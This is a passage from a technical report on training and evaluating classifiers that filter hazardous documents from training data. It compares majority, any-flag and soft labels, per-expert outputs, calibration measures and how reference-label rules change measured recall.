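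The time adjudication takes also matters. If each adjudication took as long as 20 readings, adjudicating every flag would yield 106 correct hazardous examples, fewer than the 128 from a simple tie-break.

Okasa and colleagues found that additional training sentences helped most with rare categories, although the gains became small after about 2,000 sentences. This favours labelling more documents while hazardous examples are scarce. Krause and colleagues trained a classifier on about 1.7 million images with ordinary labels and used only 3,737 adjudicated images to choose its settings. The classifier was about as accurate as an individual specialist. They had also enlarged the training set, used sharper images and changed the model, so it is unclear how much the adjudicated images contributed. They did not test adjudicated labels for training.

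A developer could divide the 30,000 readings in a similar way. If a preliminary screen raised the share of hazardous documents to one in ten, 6,000 readings would cover three votes on each of about 1,480 documents and the adjudication of disputes. This set would contain about 148 hazardous documents, enough to help choose the classifier's settings. The developer could use the other 24,000 readings to label about 17,800 documents for training, having one expert read each document and adjudicating every flag. This would produce about 136 correct hazardous examples, compared with 170 if all 30,000 readings went to training labels.

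## Training on soft labels and on each expert's own votes

Soft labels keep the experts' disagreements in the training data, so the classifier can learn which kinds of document divide the experts. They require no extra reading by the experts and only a small change to the training procedure.

### The loss for a divided vote

During training, a loss function measures how far the classifier's score for a document, s, is from the document's label. The usual choice is cross-entropy. If the label is a vote share v, the cross-entropy is

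loss = −v log s − (1 − v) log(1 − s).

For a yes-or-no label, v is 1 or 0, so one of the two terms is zero. The same formula therefore works for all four rules, which differ only in the value of v.

A classifier first computes a number that can take any value, the logit z, and converts it into a score with s = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training then adjusts the classifier to lower the loss. The direction and size of the adjustment depend on the gradient, the slope of the loss as the logit changes:

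gradient = −v(1 − s) + (1 − v)s = s − v.

The gradient is the score minus the vote share, so training lowers a score that is above the vote share and raises one that is below it. The table shows this for the review article that two of five experts flagged, which has a vote share of 0.4.

| Current score | Loss with soft label 0.4 | Gradient, soft label (0.4) | Gradient, majority vote (0) | Gradient, any-flag (1) |
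|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.42 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

Training on the soft label moves the score towards 0.4 and stops there. Training on the majority label keeps pushing the score towards 0, and training on the any-flag label keeps pushing it towards 1. Even at 0.4, the best possible score, the soft-label loss is 0.67, because no score can match both the experts who flagged the document and those who didn't. A high loss on disputed documents therefore doesn't mean the classifier is bad.

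### One random vote at a time

A classifier usually goes through its training data many times. On each pass, the developer could draw one of the article's five votes at random and use it as an ordinary yes-or-no label. The label is then 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6, so the average loss is −0.4 log s − 0.6 log(1 − s), the same as with the soft label. The average gradient is also the same:

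0.4(s − 1) + 0.6s = s − 0.4.

Only the noise differs. The gradient is now either s − 1 or s, with a variance of v(1 − v), or 0.24 for this article. The variance is zero when the experts are unanimous, so all the extra noise comes from disputed documents. Drawing votes is useful because it works with training software that accepts only yes-or-no labels.

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, tried both methods on photographs. They collected 511,400 judgments from crowd workers, about 51 per image, on 10,000 tiny images in ten categories such as cats, ships and horses. They then trained eight kinds of neural network on either the vote distributions or the usual single labels.

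On other images from the same collection, soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5%. On images further from the training data, such as zebras in the horse category, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. The networks also became much less confident when they were wrong, but only slightly less confident when they were right. In a separate comparison, networks trained on randomly drawn votes matched people's answers about as well as networks trained on soft labels did.

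*Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) compared the two methods more closely on the same images. The average cross-entropy between a network's predictions and the full set of votes (lower is better) was 0.51 with either method and 0.73 with majority labels. Accuracy barely changed (87% versus 86%), so training on all the votes mostly improved predictions of how people would split.

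When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept only five votes per image, random draws did slightly better than soft labels (0.560 against 0.586). Cycling through the five votes in a fixed order also did slightly better (0.565). Single votes beat soft labels in all 12 of their comparisons, which used 5 to 50 votes per image. But they repeated each comparison only five times, and no difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

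Training on single votes and training on soft labels can perform differently even though they have the same average loss. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found that networks trained on single votes reached flatter solutions, where small changes to the network affect the loss less, but they did not establish that the flatness caused the improvement. A fixed voting order worked as well as a random one, so randomness alone does not explain the improvement.

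A developer who draws votes should draw new ones on every pass. Keeping the same draw for 50 passes raised the cross-entropy from 0.50 to 0.67 because the network fit individual votes.

### Experiments with text

In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) used a method closer to a document filter. They trained only a small classifier on top of a large pretrained model's numerical representation of each item. They tested it on photographs selected to include many disputed ones, politeness ratings, and sentence pairs that annotators had labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

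The table compares majority labels with soft labels. KL divergence measures how far the predictions are from the votes. It is the soft-label loss minus the lowest value that loss could take, so a perfect match scores 0.

| Data | Votes per item | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, soft | KL divergence, majority | KL divergence, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
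| Politeness | 6.7 on average | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| Photographs | about 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Models trained on soft labels matched the votes better on all three datasets and were more accurate on one. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction in KL divergence of 32%, but the average from these figures is about 20%, and only the photograph dataset reached 32%. The politeness dataset, where the reduction was 16%, is the most relevant to hazard labels because it used text and had relatively few votes.

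These gains might come simply from discouraging overconfidence, which label smoothing does with only one label per document. In label smoothing, the developer makes every label slightly less certain by the same amount, for example by replacing 1 with 0.95 and 0 with 0.05. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested whether label smoothing could replace soft labels, using the same collection of sentence pairs and five strengths of smoothing.

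Smoothing brought predictions closer to the votes. The KL divergence was 0.226 with majority labels, 0.175 with the best smoothing and 0.136 with soft labels. But smoothing did not make the classifier's uncertainty match the annotators' disagreement any better. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with majority labels, at most 0.49 with smoothing, and 0.64 with soft labels. The strongest smoothing matched the votes slightly better than soft labels on the most disputed third of the items, but its KL divergence was more than twice that of soft labels on the clearest third. Strong smoothing would therefore be a poor choice for a corpus in which most documents are obviously harmless.

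Soft labels also kept their advantage when Kohli trained on 80 annotators' votes and tested on the votes of the other 20. The classifier had therefore learned something about people beyond the annotators in its training data. But all 100 came from the same pool, so a developer can't assume that virologists' labels would predict security specialists' votes.

### How many reviewers soft labels need

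Kohli also varied the number of votes per item and calculated how much of the full improvement over majority labels remained. Kohli tested the sentence pairs and 990 chatbot conversations that people had rated as safe or unsafe. In the table, "match" means KL divergence and "disputes" means how well the classifier's uncertainty tracks disagreement.

| Votes per item | Sentence pairs: match | Sentence pairs: disputes | Safety: match | Safety: disputes |
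|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% | 93% | 69% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |

Three votes per item are therefore enough for a classifier to learn roughly how people vote, but it needs many more to learn which items they will disagree on. Predicting disagreement matters if the developer wants the classifier to pick out documents for further review. The safety ratings resemble hazard labels more closely, but 83.5% of those conversations had a majority of unsafe votes, whereas hazardous documents are rare. Kohli describes the safety experiment as exploratory.

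These results do not show that a developer should pay for ten reviewers per document, because Kohli kept the number of items fixed. A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between more documents and more votes on each. If one document in 100 is hazardous, 30,000 votes would cover about 100 hazardous documents at three votes each, but only about 30 at ten votes each.

With so few votes, each soft label is imprecise. Suppose 40% of all qualified experts would flag the review article. Three randomly chosen reviewers would give it a soft label of 0 in 22% of cases, 0.33 in 43%, 0.67 in 29% and 1 in 6%. Each of these labels is wrong, but they average 0.4, so a classifier trained on many similar articles should learn to score them near 0.4.

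The average soft label does not change with the size of the panel, unlike the average hard label. With three reviewers, the average hard label for such articles would be 0.35 under majority vote and 0.78 under the any-flag rule. With five reviewers, the any-flag average would rise to 0.92. A developer who uses soft labels can therefore combine documents that had two, three or five reviewers without making some look more hazardous than others.

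### Shrinking a vote share towards the average

Averaging over similar documents works less well for unusual documents, where the classifier may fit one panel's votes too closely. The developer can reduce this risk by moving each vote share towards the average for the sample, a, as though m extra reviewers had voted at the average rate:

adjusted label = (flags + m × a) / (n + m).

If the average vote share is 0.1 and m is 2, a document that one of three reviewers flagged gets a label of 0.24 instead of 0.33, while one that ten of 30 reviewers flagged gets 0.32. The adjustment has less effect on documents with more real votes. It also lowers the label of a document that all three reviewers flagged from 1 to 0.64, so the developer may need a lower removal threshold.

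The developer can choose m by hiding one vote on each document and finding the value that best predicts the hidden votes from the others. If experts flag virology papers much more often than other documents, the virology papers should have their own average. Otherwise the adjustment would make hazardous virology papers look safer than they are.

Kohli tested a version that moves labels towards an equal split between the categories. With ten votes per item, a small adjustment reduced the KL divergence from 0.150 to 0.137, close to the 0.136 from 100 votes. With three votes, the small adjustment made almost no difference, and a larger one increased the divergence considerably.

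An equal split is also a bad starting point for hazard labels. Even if the developer added only half an imaginary vote to each side, a document that none of three reviewers had flagged would get a label of 0.125, and the classifier would learn to predict that one expert in eight wants to remove ordinary text.

### A vote share is not the probability of hazard

In the three-expert example, a document with a soft label of 0.33 has only about a 0.7% chance of being hazardous, and one with a soft label of 0.67 has a 35% chance. It is easy to mistake the soft label itself for this probability.

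The vote share doesn't account for how rare hazardous documents are or how often the experts make mistakes. The soft labels of all 10,000 documents sum to 575, and 495 of that comes from harmless documents.

This does little damage if the experts' errors are random. A classifier that can tell hazardous documents from harmless ones would learn to score the hazardous ones near 0.8, since 80% of experts flag them, and the harmless ones near 0.05. Any threshold between those scores would separate the two groups, even though neither score is a probability of hazard.

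Systematic errors are a bigger problem. In the earlier virology batch, a paper that only the virologist flagged had a 59% probability of being hazardous but a soft label of 0.33. A paper that only the two generalists flagged had a 16% probability but a soft label of 0.67. Training on these labels would teach the classifier to rank the second kind of paper as more hazardous than the first, and no removal threshold could correct that.

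One remedy is to train on the estimated probability of hazard instead of the vote share. This probability is also between 0 and 1, so the same loss function works. The developer can calculate it with Bayes' rule if the experts' error rates are known, or with the Dawid–Skene method if they are not.

Kohli argues against using Dawid–Skene when disagreement is informative. On a second set of safety ratings, where almost every rater had judged almost every conversation, Dawid–Skene gave one answer a probability above 99% in 98% of conversations. With ten votes per conversation, the KL divergence from the full set of votes was 4.29 for Dawid–Skene and 0.32 for simple vote shares.

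That comparison shows that Dawid–Skene is bad at predicting how people vote, a task it was not designed for. Kohli used the votes as the standard, so the experiment cannot show whether the method was right about which conversations were unsafe, if there was a right answer.

The vote share is the better training target when no hidden fact about the document would settle the experts' disagreement. If the five experts differ only in how much risk they accept when labeling the review article, another expert's reading would reveal only that person's risk tolerance. Singh and colleagues argue more generally that when annotators legitimately disagree, the classifier should learn the distribution of their votes.

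When a classifier predicts the share of experts who would want a document removed, a threshold of 0.3 removes the documents for which the predicted share is at least 30%. The developer can explain this policy and others can criticise it. A Dawid–Skene probability would be misleading here, because the method would treat some experts' tolerance for risk as a tendency to make mistakes.

Real disagreements will usually involve both facts and tolerance. A developer could separate them by asking experts first whether a document contains a usable method and then whether they would remove a document that did. If the probability of a usable method is 0.59 and 80% of experts would remove such a document, the training target is 0.59 × 0.8, or 0.47. This requires more careful questions but not necessarily more readings. Nobody appears to have tested this approach on hazard labels.

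### One output for each expert

A vote share does not record who cast the votes, so the classifier cannot learn that a virologist's flag means something different from a generalist's. Some researchers therefore train classifiers to predict each annotator's vote separately. This approach belongs to perspectivism, the view that differences between annotators are information that should be kept in both training and testing.

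*Dealing with Disagreements* describes a classifier that has a separate output for each annotator but shares most of its layers among them. The loss for each document includes only the outputs for annotators who labelled it. Everyone's labels help to train the shared layers. In the experiments, the final prediction was the majority vote of all the outputs.

The main test used 27,665 social media posts. About three of 18 annotators judged each post for hate speech. A classifier with a separate output for each annotator had an F1 score of 0.59, compared with 0.57 for one trained on majority labels. Precision rose from 50% to 59%, but recall fell from 69% to 60%. A developer worried about missing hazardous documents would not want that change, despite the higher F1 score.

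The developer may be able to recover some of the lost recall. When the classifier missed a hateful post, its outputs were usually more divided than on harmless posts. *Dealing with Disagreements* suggests counting a "no" from a sharply divided set of outputs as a "yes", but does not test this. For hazard labels, the developer could instead lower the number of "yes" outputs needed to flag a document.

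Giving each annotator a separate output adds little computation. Training took 22 minutes, compared with 21 for the single-output classifier and 158 for a separate model for each annotator. The separate models also had a lower F1 score (0.54), probably because some had too few labels to learn from.

Shared layers do not fully solve that problem. In a second test, on comments that express emotions, separate outputs beat majority labels for only two of six emotions. Six of the 82 annotators had labelled fewer than 100 training comments each, and only 1.6% to 4% of labels were positive, so some outputs had no positive examples. When the data was restricted to the 53 annotators with over 1,000 labels each, separate outputs did better for four of the six emotions, although most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

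The same shortage is likely with hazard labels. If 30 experts share 30,000 readings and 1% of documents are hazardous, each expert reads only about ten hazardous ones. Three experts would read about 100 each. If a preliminary screen raised the share of hazardous documents to 10%, the 30 experts would also read about 100 each.

Combining experts into groups is another way to get more labels per output. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, grouping annotators who tend to agree also outperformed training a separate model of each annotator. A developer could have one output for virologists and another for generalists, but this would hide any virologist's disagreement with the rest of the group.

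### Predicting individual annotators

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third round of Learning with Disagreements, a public competition in which 15 teams submitted predictions. The competition covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and the logical relation between sentences. One task was to predict the distribution of votes on each item, and the other was to predict each annotator's answer.

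The three best teams on the first task all predicted individual annotators' answers and then combined them into a soft label. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the second-place system, which gave a large language model ten examples of an annotator's earlier judgments and asked it to predict the next one. The winning team also used earlier judgments, and found that adding demographic details made hardly any difference. Demographic details helped some of the smaller models more.

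Running a large language model once per expert on hundreds of millions of documents would be too expensive for most developers. They could instead run it on a sample and train the small classifier on the votes it predicts.

Individual annotators' answers were much harder to predict in some datasets than in others. In the irony dataset, 506 annotators had provided an average of about 186 labels each. The winning team got 29% of the answers wrong, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common answer, and no other team did significantly better than guessing. In the dataset on the relation between sentences, four annotators had labelled nearly all 500 items, and the best team got 12% of the answers wrong, compared with 35% for guessing.

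This suggests that per-expert outputs would work better with a small panel whose members all read the same documents than with a large, changing one. But the four annotators had written explanations for their answers, and the best systems used these as input. A filter would have no expert explanation for a new document, so the advantage would probably be smaller.

### Choosing the panel after training

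Separate outputs for each expert let a developer change the aggregation rule without collecting new labels or retraining the classifier. Suppose the outputs for a virology paper are 0.7 for the virologist and 0.3 and 0.1 for the two generalists, and a score above 0.5 counts as a flag. Majority vote keeps the paper, while the any-flag rule and a rule that uses only the virologist's output for virology papers both remove it. A developer who stores all three scores for every document can compare what each rule would remove before choosing one.

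*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) provides a formal procedure for choosing whose judgment counts. The developer specifies the composition of a jury, for example three virologists, two vaccine researchers and a security specialist. The system then repeatedly draws people who fit that composition from those who labelled the training data, predicts how each would judge the new document, and combines the results across the simulated juries. The developer therefore has to make the choice explicitly, whereas with an ordinary soft label it depends on who happened to be available for labelling.

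*Whose opinions matter?* (Akhtar, Basile and Patti, 2021) proposed an "inclusive" ensemble for detecting hate speech. It trains a separate model for each group of annotators and flags a text if any group's model does. This applies the any-flag rule to predicted votes instead of actual ones, and it could avoid many of the false flags that are a serious drawback of the ordinary rule.

In the three-expert example, the any-flag rule marked 14% of harmless documents as hazardous because each expert wrongly flagged a random 5%. A model trained on one expert's votes cannot predict which documents she will flag by accident. If it otherwise separates hazardous documents from harmless ones, it will score the harmless ones near 0.05, well below a threshold of 0.5. Applying the any-flag rule to the three models would then add almost no false flags. But if an expert consistently flags harmless papers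 on vaccine production, her model will learn to flag them too, and the rule will remove them.

The predicted votes all depend on the same text and mostly the same layers, so they can share a mistake that the real experts would not. A developer should therefore not multiply their odds together as though several people had read the document independently.

The panel is also limited to people whose judgments the classifier has learned. Every annotator in the Learning with Disagreements test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test predictions for new annotators, as Leonardelli and colleagues note. A developer who later recruits a specialist in a neglected subject will have to collect labels from that specialist before adding an output for them.

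## Calibration, and testing a classifier when experts disagree

Suppose 30% of all qualified experts would flag a certain kind of document, and five randomly chosen experts review each one. A classifier that fits its training labels perfectly scores these documents at their average label, which is 0.16 under majority vote, 0.83 under the any-flag rule and 0.30 with soft labels.

All three scores are calibrated, but they estimate different probabilities. The first is the probability that at least three of five experts would flag the document, the second that at least one of the five would, and the third that a randomly chosen expert would.

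| Experts who would flag the document | Score, majority labels | Score, any-flag labels | Score, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.84 | over 0.99 | 0.70 |

A developer who wants to remove every document that at least 30% of experts would flag can use any of these classifiers, with a removal threshold of 0.16 for majority labels, 0.83 for any-flag labels or 0.30 for soft labels. A threshold of 0.5 removes documents that at least half of experts would flag if the classifier was trained on majority or soft labels, but it removes documents that as few as 13% would flag if the classifier was trained on any-flag labels.

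This conversion assumes a perfect fit, which is harder to achieve with some labels than others. If 1% of experts would flag a document, a five-person panel using majority vote has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of labelling it hazardous. If 5% would flag it, the chance is about 1 in 860. A classifier would need an enormous sample to learn the difference. Under the any-flag rule, the chances are 5% and 23%.

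### How majority labels inflate scores

Cheng and colleagues derived how majority labels affect a simple classifier that computes a document's logit as a weighted sum of the document's features. The ratios between the weights determine how the classifier ranks documents. The overall scale of the weights determines how quickly the score rises from 0 to 1 as documents become more hazardous.

In the basic version of the model, each expert flags a document with exactly the probability given by the true weights. If the classifier trains on every vote, the average label equals that probability, so with enough documents training recovers both the proportions and the scale of those weights.

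If 55% of experts would flag a document, a majority of a five-person panel will flag it 59% of the time, and a majority of a 25-person panel will flag it 69% of the time. The probability of a majority flag therefore rises more steeply than the probability of a single expert's flag, and the steepness grows roughly with the square root of the number of reviewers, m. Training on majority labels fits this steeper curve by multiplying all the weights by a factor that grows with √m. The ranking stays correct, but the scores become too extreme as predictions of what one expert would do. For a document that 30% of experts would flag, the majority score falls from 0.16 with five reviewers to 0.02 with 25, while the soft-label score stays at 0.30.

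Majority vote also wastes a larger share of the experts' work as the panel grows. In the standard case of normally distributed features, the variance of the estimated proportions falls as 1/m, where m is the number of reviewers, if the classifier trains on every vote, but only as 1/√m if it trains on majority labels. Going from five reviewers to 20 therefore cuts the variance to a quarter in the first case and to a half in the second. The gap arises because a majority label is informative only if it could easily have gone the other way, which is true of fewer documents when the panel is larger.

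Majority labels alone aren't enough to correct the inflated scale. Cheng and colleagues prove that different scales can produce exactly the same labels, so the developer also needs to know how many people voted and how their votes depend on the logit. A developer who publishes only majority labels should at least include the panel size.

The theorem makes the strong assumptions that experts vote independently and agree on which features make a document more hazardous. Some experts may be more consistent than others, but on any given document all of them must tend towards the same label. These assumptions fail if a virologist recognises a danger that most generalists miss, or if experts differ in how much risk they accept.

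Majority labels are sometimes the better choice even within the model. If the developer assumes the wrong curve for how votes depend on the logit, adding votes per document eventually stops improving the ranking learned from individual votes, while the ranking learned from majority labels keeps improving slowly. Majority labels also lose little when experts are nearly evenly divided on most documents. But these results describe what happens as panels grow, so they are a weak guide to choosing between the methods with three or five reviewers.

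Cheng and colleagues tested the theory on 108 photographs of two similar blue bird species, with 39 votes per photograph. Training on every vote gave lower classification error and better calibration than training on majority labels. They also used the tiny images from Peterson and colleagues' study, more than 80% of which had unanimous votes. The two methods hardly differed on the full collection, but training on every vote was better on 441 harder images, where at most 90% of annotators agreed.

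### Two measures of calibration

To compute expected calibration error (ECE), the tester groups documents with similar scores, finds the gap in each group between the average score and the fraction of positive documents, and averages the gaps, weighting them by group size. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each document's score and its label. Lower values are better for both measures.

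For example, a classifier might score 80 test documents at 0.1 and another 20 at 0.6. If four of the 80 and ten of the 20 are positive, then

ECE = 0.8 × |0.1 − 0.05| + 0.2 × |0.6 − 0.5| = 0.06

Brier score = (4 × 0.9² + 76 × 0.1² + 10 × 0.4² + 10 × 0.6²) / 100 = 0.092.

A second classifier that scored all 100 documents at 0.14, the overall share of positives, would have a perfect ECE of 0, although it cannot tell the documents apart. Its Brier score would be 0.120, worse than the first classifier's, because the Brier score also depends on how well the scores separate positives from negatives.

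Both measures can mislead when hazardous documents are rare. If 1% of documents are hazardous, scoring every document at 0.01 gives an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of about 0.01. A developer should also check calibration among documents that score near the removal threshold.

### Calibration to the majority label

Both measures need labels to compare scores with, and testers usually use the majority vote. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue that this is the wrong standard for questions on which people inherently disagree. For example, if 30% of experts would flag each of 100 documents, a large enough panel will give every document a majority label of 0. A classifier that scores every document at 0.3 exactly matches the share of experts who would flag it but has an ECE of 0.3, while one that scores every document at 0 has a perfect ECE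 of 0.

Baan and colleagues showed the problem on some of the sentence pairs with 100 votes each that Kohli later used. They compared a language model, RoBERTa, with an "oracle" whose predictions were the actual vote shares. Measured against majority labels, the oracle had an ECE of 0.25 and RoBERTa had 0.14. They then applied temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all of a classifier's logits by one constant. It reduced RoBERTa's ECE to 0.03, but the average distance between its predictions and the votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The correction made both large errors and nearly exact predictions less common.

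They propose three measures that use the full set of votes. The first is the distance between the predicted and actual vote shares, which for a hazard label is the difference between the classifier's score and the vote share. The second compares the classifier's uncertainty with the annotators', and the third checks whether both rank the possible answers in the same order. The last two are less useful for yes-or-no labels. A score of 0.8 and a vote share of 0.2 have the same uncertainty even though they indicate opposite answers, and ranking two answers only shows which one has the majority.

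The distance measure requires many votes per document. If 30% of experts would flag a document, a perfect score of 0.3 will differ on average by 0.21 from the vote share of three reviewers and by 0.08 from that of 20. To find out how small an error was realistic, Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 votes on each sentence pair and treated their distribution as a prediction. RoBERTa's errors were often much larger than this benchmark's, even after temperature scaling.

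With few votes per document, a developer can use the Brier score instead and compare each score with individual votes. If a share p of experts would flag a document and the classifier scores it at s, the expected squared error against one randomly chosen expert's vote is

(s − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term is the same for every classifier, so differences in the Brier score depend only on how close each classifier's score is to p. For the document that 30% of experts would flag, the expected error is 0.21 for the soft-label score, 0.23 for the majority score and 0.49 for the any-flag score. A large test set with one or two votes per document is therefore enough to compare how well classifiers predict expert opinion, provided the voters are typical of the experts whose opinion matters.

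In Kohli's results, which classifier was better calibrated depended on the standard. Against majority labels, the classifier trained on majority labels had an ECE of 0.036 and the one trained on soft labels had 0.098. Against vote shares, the figures were 0.090 and 0.031. Researchers are still proposing new calibration measures for soft labels, such as *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (2026).

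Baan and colleagues' argument and the case for training on vote shares apply fully only when the classifier should predict the votes themselves. If experts disagree about a fact, such as whether a method works, an adjudicated label is a better standard.

### Better labels or softer labels

When a developer replaces old labels with soft labels from a new panel, the new votes may correct mistakes in the old labels, and the classifier also learns how divided the reviewers were. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, point out that earlier studies, including Peterson and colleagues', did not separate these effects.

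They recruited 480 people to relabel images of digits, with about six people per image. Some images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Others were deliberately ambiguous digits, generated by one neural network and labelled by another. For each digit from 0 to 9, people said whether the image showed it, and they could answer "unsure". The new majority label differed from the original for about 3% of the MNIST images and 33% of the generated ones.

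Pavlovic and colleagues trained three kinds of small neural network on the original labels, the new majority labels or the new soft labels. The change in accuracy from original to new majority labels shows the benefit of relabelling, and the change from majority to soft labels shows the benefit of keeping the disagreement. The table shows the range of gains across the three networks, in percentage points, with accuracy measured against the new majority labels.

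| Test images | Gain from relabelling | Further gain from soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undisputed | −0.9 to +0.6 | +1.2 to +1.9 |
| MNIST, disputed | −0.4 to +1.7 | +0.9 to +4.9 |
| Generated, undisputed | +9.0 to +14.8 | +4.0 to +7.1 |
| Generated, disputed | +0.7 to +4.4 | +4.4 to +6.3 |

Relabelling helped most on generated images where people agreed with one another but the original label was often wrong. Soft labels helped in every group, although many of the gains on MNIST were small compared with the variation between training runs.

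Soft labels helped more with matching the votes on disputed images. For the most capable network, the KL divergence on disputed MNIST images was 2.21 with the original labels, 1.66 with the new majority labels and 0.67 with soft labels. On undisputed images, it was about 0.18 with all three.

A developer who replaces a language model's labels with expert votes should make the same comparison by training one classifier on the experts' majority labels and another on their soft labels. Otherwise, the developer may credit soft labels with corrections that would have come from any rule for combining the votes. The sizes of these gains probably won't carry over. Pavlovic and colleagues warn against applying the results to language tasks or specialised fields, and their soft labels also included each person's own uncertainty, which a plain vote share leaves out.

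### One classifier, three recall figures

The reference labels affect measured recall even more directly. Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues note in *Discrepancy Ratio* that earlier work on noisy labels focused on training rather than on evaluating models when annotators disagree.

Imagine a test set of 1,000 documents, each reviewed by three experts. A filter with a fixed threshold removes 126 of them.

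| Flags (of 3) | Documents | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 16 | 2% |
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 2 | 60 | 42 | 70% |
| 3 | 40 | 38 | 95% |

The next table measures the same 126 removals against three sets of reference labels.

| Rule for the reference labels | Hazardous documents | Recall | False-flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-flag | 200 | 55% | 2.0% | 87% |
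| Majority | 100 | 80% | 5.1% | 63% |
| Unanimity | 40 | 95% | 9.2% | 30% |

A developer could truthfully report a recall of 55%, 80% or 95% for this filter, depending on the rule for calling a document hazardous. A stricter rule raises recall, because the documents that still count as hazardous are the obvious ones. It also lowers precision. A recall figure means little unless the developer also states the rule and the number of reviewers.

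The purpose of the filter should determine the reference labels, whatever rule produced the training labels. If the developer wants to remove everything that any specialist considers dangerous, any-flag labels are the right test. If the developer wants to know whether a document contains a method that works, the best test is adjudication by people who know the subject. If the experts differ only in how much risk they accept, the developer can test against vote shares and report what share of experts would object to the documents that remain. The developer should choose the reference labels before seeing any results, since that choice alone can change measured recall by 40 percentage points.

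To compare classifiers trained under different rules, the developer should test them against the same reference labels and set each classifier's threshold so that they all remove the same number of documents. At a shared threshold of 0.5, a classifier trained on any-flag labels would usually have the highest recall simply because it removes the most documents.

### Comparing filters with different experts

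Research on search engines offers some reassurance about comparing classifiers when experts disagree. Search engine tests also rely on human judgments, about which documents are relevant to a query. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, examined test collections from TREC, a series of workshops in which research groups compare search systems. The assessors' judgments differed substantially, but the systems ranked in very similar orders whichever assessors' judgments were used.

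Urbano, Marrero and colleagues (2012), in *Overview of EIREX 2010*, give a small example of how much scores can change with the choice of judge. Their students built 24 search systems and judged the relevance of about 100 web pages for each query. Two people judged the pages for 17 of the 20 queries, with an average kappa of 0.42. The researchers scored every system 1,000 times, randomly choosing one of the two judges for each of those 17 queries. The systems' average scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.70 on a 0-to-1 scale, while a typical system's score had a standard deviation of 0.02 across the 1,000 tests. Changing the judges would therefore not make the worst system look like the best, but the order of the top four, which were within 0.016 of one another, is much less certain.

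Hazard classifiers may not show the same stability, because a classifier trained under one rule has an advantage when the reference labels follow that rule. Kohli's two calibration results reversed for this reason. Pavlovic and colleagues found a similar reversal in accuracy on the disputed generated images. Against the original labels, networks trained on those labels scored 77% to 88%, and networks trained on the new human labels scored 48% to 59%. Against the new majority labels, the networks trained on the original labels fell to 54–56%, and those trained on the new human labels rose to 55–65%. Voorhees's result is therefore a better guide for comparing two filters trained on the same labels than for comparing two trained on different labels.

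### Uncertain reference labels

A single set of reference labels also hides how uncertain the test result is. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in AI systems for diagnosing skin conditions. They warn that treating uncertain labels as certain can lead testers to overestimate a system's future performance.

Stutz and colleagues divide the uncertainty into two parts. Annotation uncertainty comes from a lack of reliable labels, so more or better reviewers can reduce it. Inherent uncertainty comes from limits on what reviewers can observe. For example, a photograph of a rash may not contain enough information for a diagnosis, however many dermatologists look at it.

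Hazard labels can have both annotation uncertainty and inherent uncertainty. A careless vote or a gap in a panel's knowledge causes annotation uncertainty. If a document describes a method that nobody has tried, its text may not reveal whether the method works, so the uncertainty is inherent. Disagreement caused by different risk tolerances fits neither category well, because the experts may not be uncertain about the document.

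The developer could show the uncertainty by testing the filter against each expert's votes separately and reporting the range, or by comparing the filter with the experts. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) used cases that three dermatologists had all reviewed, so it could leave out one at a time and compare that person with the AI models. For hazard labels, the developer could measure how well the filter and the left-out expert each agree with the other two experts. If experts catch only 70% of what their colleagues flag, a filter that also catches 70%, with no more false flags, performs about as well as another expert.

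### Testing only on undisputed documents

Removing disputed documents from a test set makes the reference labels more reliable, but it also makes the test easier. In the invented test set, 160 of the 1,000 documents have one or two flags. If the developer drops them, the filter catches 38 of the 40 remaining hazardous documents and wrongly removes 16 of the 800 harmless ones. Compared with scoring against majority labels on the full set, the same filter's recall rises from 80% to 95%, its false-flag rate falls from 5.1% to 2.0%, and its precision rises from 63% to 70%.

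The dropped documents include 60 of the 100 that a majority considered hazardous. A test set that includes only items reviewers agree on, as BioTIER does for its prompts, also cannot measure performance on the items they disagree on.

Medical researchers sometimes exclude only exact ties. In *An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens differentiating cutaneous high-grade squamous proliferations*, six pathologists each chose between two diagnoses for samples of skin growths. The study left out samples with a three-to-three split when it calculated the panel's accuracy for each diagnosis. Excluding samples is reasonable when there is no majority, but readers need to know how many the study excluded.

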